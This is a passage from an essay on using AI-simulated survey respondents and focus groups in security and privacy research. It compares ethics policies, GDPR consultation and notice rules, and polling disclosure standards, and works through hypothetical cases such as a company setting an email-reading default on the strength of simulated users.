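Li and colleagues caution anyone who uses their benchmark against decision-critical and normative use. They release it for evaluating simulations, not for "predicting or prescribing user behavior". Rothschild and colleagues come close to this position, writing that replacing human judgement with AI in high-stakes or value-laden tasks raises more substantial methodological and ethical concerns than using AI to assist people.

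Pew Research Center has the strictest policy, though it applies only to Pew. It interviews only real people and has tested simulated respondents for its own learning, never for its reports. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that asking real people would still be a core point of polling because polls give the public a voice.

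Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a use was decision-critical, because a team can always say afterwards that it would have made the same choice without the simulation. Normative use can be easier to spot, because the claim often appears in the company's own words. A company that writes "our simulation shows that this default is acceptable", rather than "our simulation predicts that 80% will leave this on", is treating a forecast as permission.

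The ban leaves open what a team should do when it must decide without human evidence. Read strictly, it would stop a company facing an urgent attack from using a simulation to choose between two emergency login policies, even if its staff had no view of their own. The proposal for political parties handles such cases better because its requirements rise with the risk.

### Simulated focus groups in politics

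For Novelli and colleagues, the requirements depend first on the purpose of the focus group. If a political party wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation, they require a human group at any level of risk, because models tend to agree too easily, drift out of character and lose minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages, simulation may help, and the requirements depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The last column below applies their risk scale to security and privacy.

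| Risk in a political campaign | Minimum for comparing messages | Comparable security or privacy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Invented personas, or simulations based on data about real people | Listing reasons why users might refuse two-factor login |
| Limited, fairly reversible choices, such as scheduling | Simulations based on data about real people, with a quick human check where possible | Wording a help page |
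| Choices that could spread errors widely, such as paid advertising | Simulation with a human check, and a live test before release | Choosing a default app permission |

In Karpas's interview *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Novelli says some decisions, such as joining an alliance with another party, are too risky to base on a simulated focus group.

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented campaign. Simulated swing voters rank message A first, but three live groups respond more strongly to message B and doubt A for reasons the simulation did not produce. The party then uses simulation to look for weak points in B, rewrites it and tests it on people again. The example shows how the steps fit together, but not how often a simulation would pick the wrong message. It also leaves unclear whether medium-risk choices always require live groups, because the general rule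 allows simulations based on existing data for some of them, while the party in the example needs live groups as soon as it reaches that level. The definition of a human check does not specify a number of people or a standard of accuracy.

The paper's safeguards for simulations inside the party would transfer well to companies. One team commissions the simulation and another interprets it. Someone has the power to demand a different simulation or a human study, and outsiders audit high-stakes uses. These measures guard against what the paper calls "results shopping", in which a faction runs simulations until one supports its position, and a product manager with a launch date to meet has a similar temptation.

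They would also ban three uses: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, discouraging selected groups from voting, and refining disinformation. They admit that these bans would still need to be enforced. Security has the same problem. A simulation that accurately reproduced hurried employees would help a company train its staff, but it would also help a criminal choose the most convincing phishing email, and accuracy requirements would not prevent that.

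### Research with no human subjects

Ethics boards may lack the authority to enforce these rules, because that authority usually depends on the involvement of people. The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on research ethics, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. On a plain reading, prompting a model to play invented customers involves no such person. The Common Rule also mainly covers federally funded research, so it would not apply to most product teams.

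The two security studies fit this pattern. Giarimpampa and colleagues had approval from the University of Luxembourg's ethics panel for a study that surveyed six professionals. Li and colleagues collected no new human data and note that the experiments they re-ran had their own approvals.

Digital twins are harder to classify. Interviewing someone to build a twin is research on a human subject. But once researchers release her answers without identifying details, others may be able to simulate her on topics she never agreed to discuss, and the Common Rule may not require another review. A study that replaces a survey with a simulation can therefore go without outside review. The Menlo Report tells researchers to consider everyone their work may affect, which is a reason to keep some review. A review board could apply this by asking what decision the simulated answers will inform.

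Novelli and colleagues argue that people who join a discussion with simulated participants should know this beforehand, even if it changes how they talk. These people are human subjects, whether or not the simulated participants count as such.

### Consultation under European data protection law

The law sometimes requires privacy impact assessments, one of the uses Li and colleagues suggest for simulation. Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry one out before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must also seek, "where appropriate", the views of data subjects or their representatives on the planned processing, without compromising commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. Article 4 defines a data subject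 as an identified or identifiable natural person.

The EU's data protection authorities, then working as the Article 29 Working Party, published guidance on these assessments in 2017. It suggests seeking views through, for example, a study, a question to staff representatives or a survey of future customers. An organisation that decides not to seek views, or acts against them, should record its reasons.

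Whether simulated answers could satisfy Article 35(9) is a matter of interpretation, but the most natural reading is that they could not. A simulated participant is not a natural person, and nobody has chosen it to represent them. The guidance lists studies as ways of learning what data subjects think, so a simulation that reaches none of them does not serve that purpose, even though a company might argue that it is a kind of study. A calibrated study could qualify because of the people in it, with the simulated answers as an addition.

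The words "where appropriate" give the company more discretion. It may have a good reason not to consult anyone, for instance if a survey would reveal a security measure to attackers. A simulation could then help it think of objections it had missed. The company should record that it did not seek people's views and explain why. It should not record the simulation as a consultation.

The rules on privacy notices differ because they specify a result. Article 12 requires information to be concise, intelligible and in clear and plain language. In guidelines revised in 2018, the Working Party recommended that organisations unsure whether a notice is clear should test it, for example with user panels or readability tests. Some readability tests are formulas based on word and sentence length, so a test need not involve people. A simulated reader that flags confusing sentences could reasonably serve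 as another such test.

Simulated participants could not serve as a user panel. A model trained on thousands of privacy policies can probably interpret "legitimate interests", while many customers cannot. If simulated readers understand a notice and real ones don't, the notice still fails Article 12 of the GDPR. A company whose notice is clear meets the requirement even if it tested the notice on nobody, though it would have less evidence to show a regulator.

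### A pilot, a launch and a regulator

Suppose the company with the two-factor prompt tests a draft questionnaire on 200 simulated users. Several misunderstand a question about "security keys", so the company rewrites it and then surveys 400 real customers. Every proposal above would allow this, but the disclosure rules differ slightly. Under the software-engineering guidelines, a published paper should mention the simulated pilot, because they cover any use of a model that supports a study. AAPOR's item on AI covers collecting and processing data, and a pollster could argue that testing a draft question is neither. Readers would lose little if the company left out the pilot, since all the reported answers come from people.

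Suppose an AI company lets its agent read users' email by default because 70% of 10,000 simulated users accepted it, and it asks no real users before launch. Under Novelli and colleagues' scheme, this is a high-risk choice that needs a live test, and Li and colleagues' caution applies directly. But the company probably hasn't broken any of the research rules, because it has published no paper, polled no one and involved no human subjects.

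The GDPR could still apply if the company has users in the EU. Reading private email on this scale would very likely require an impact assessment, and the company would have to seek users' views or be able to defend not doing so. It could not truthfully write that it had consulted 10,000 users. But the authorities do not see most assessments, because Article 36 requires a company to consult them beforehand only if the assessment shows that the processing would still be high-risk without further measures. Otherwise, they might learn of the error only after a complaint, an investigation or a leak.

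Finally, suppose users do complain, and the company sends the regulator its 70% figure with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. If the report calls this a survey, it is misleading by AAPOR's definition, even if the company is not a member. Going by AAPOR's rules, the regulator should ask how many responses came from humans, how the company generated the others and who checked them. For samples not drawn at random, researchers may report precision only if they describe the model behind it and how they validated its assumptions. The company's margin would not meet this requirement without a comparison with real users.

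The regulator should also ask how many personas and prompts the company tried, and whether the company would have changed the default if only 40% of simulated participants had accepted. If so, the simulation was decision-critical. Otherwise, the figure played no part in the decision and does little to defend it.

To check the 70% figure, the regulator could have the company show the default to a random sample of users, explain it clearly, and record how many keep it. Even if 70% kept it, the regulator would still have to decide whether the company may read the email of the other 30% until they find the setting.
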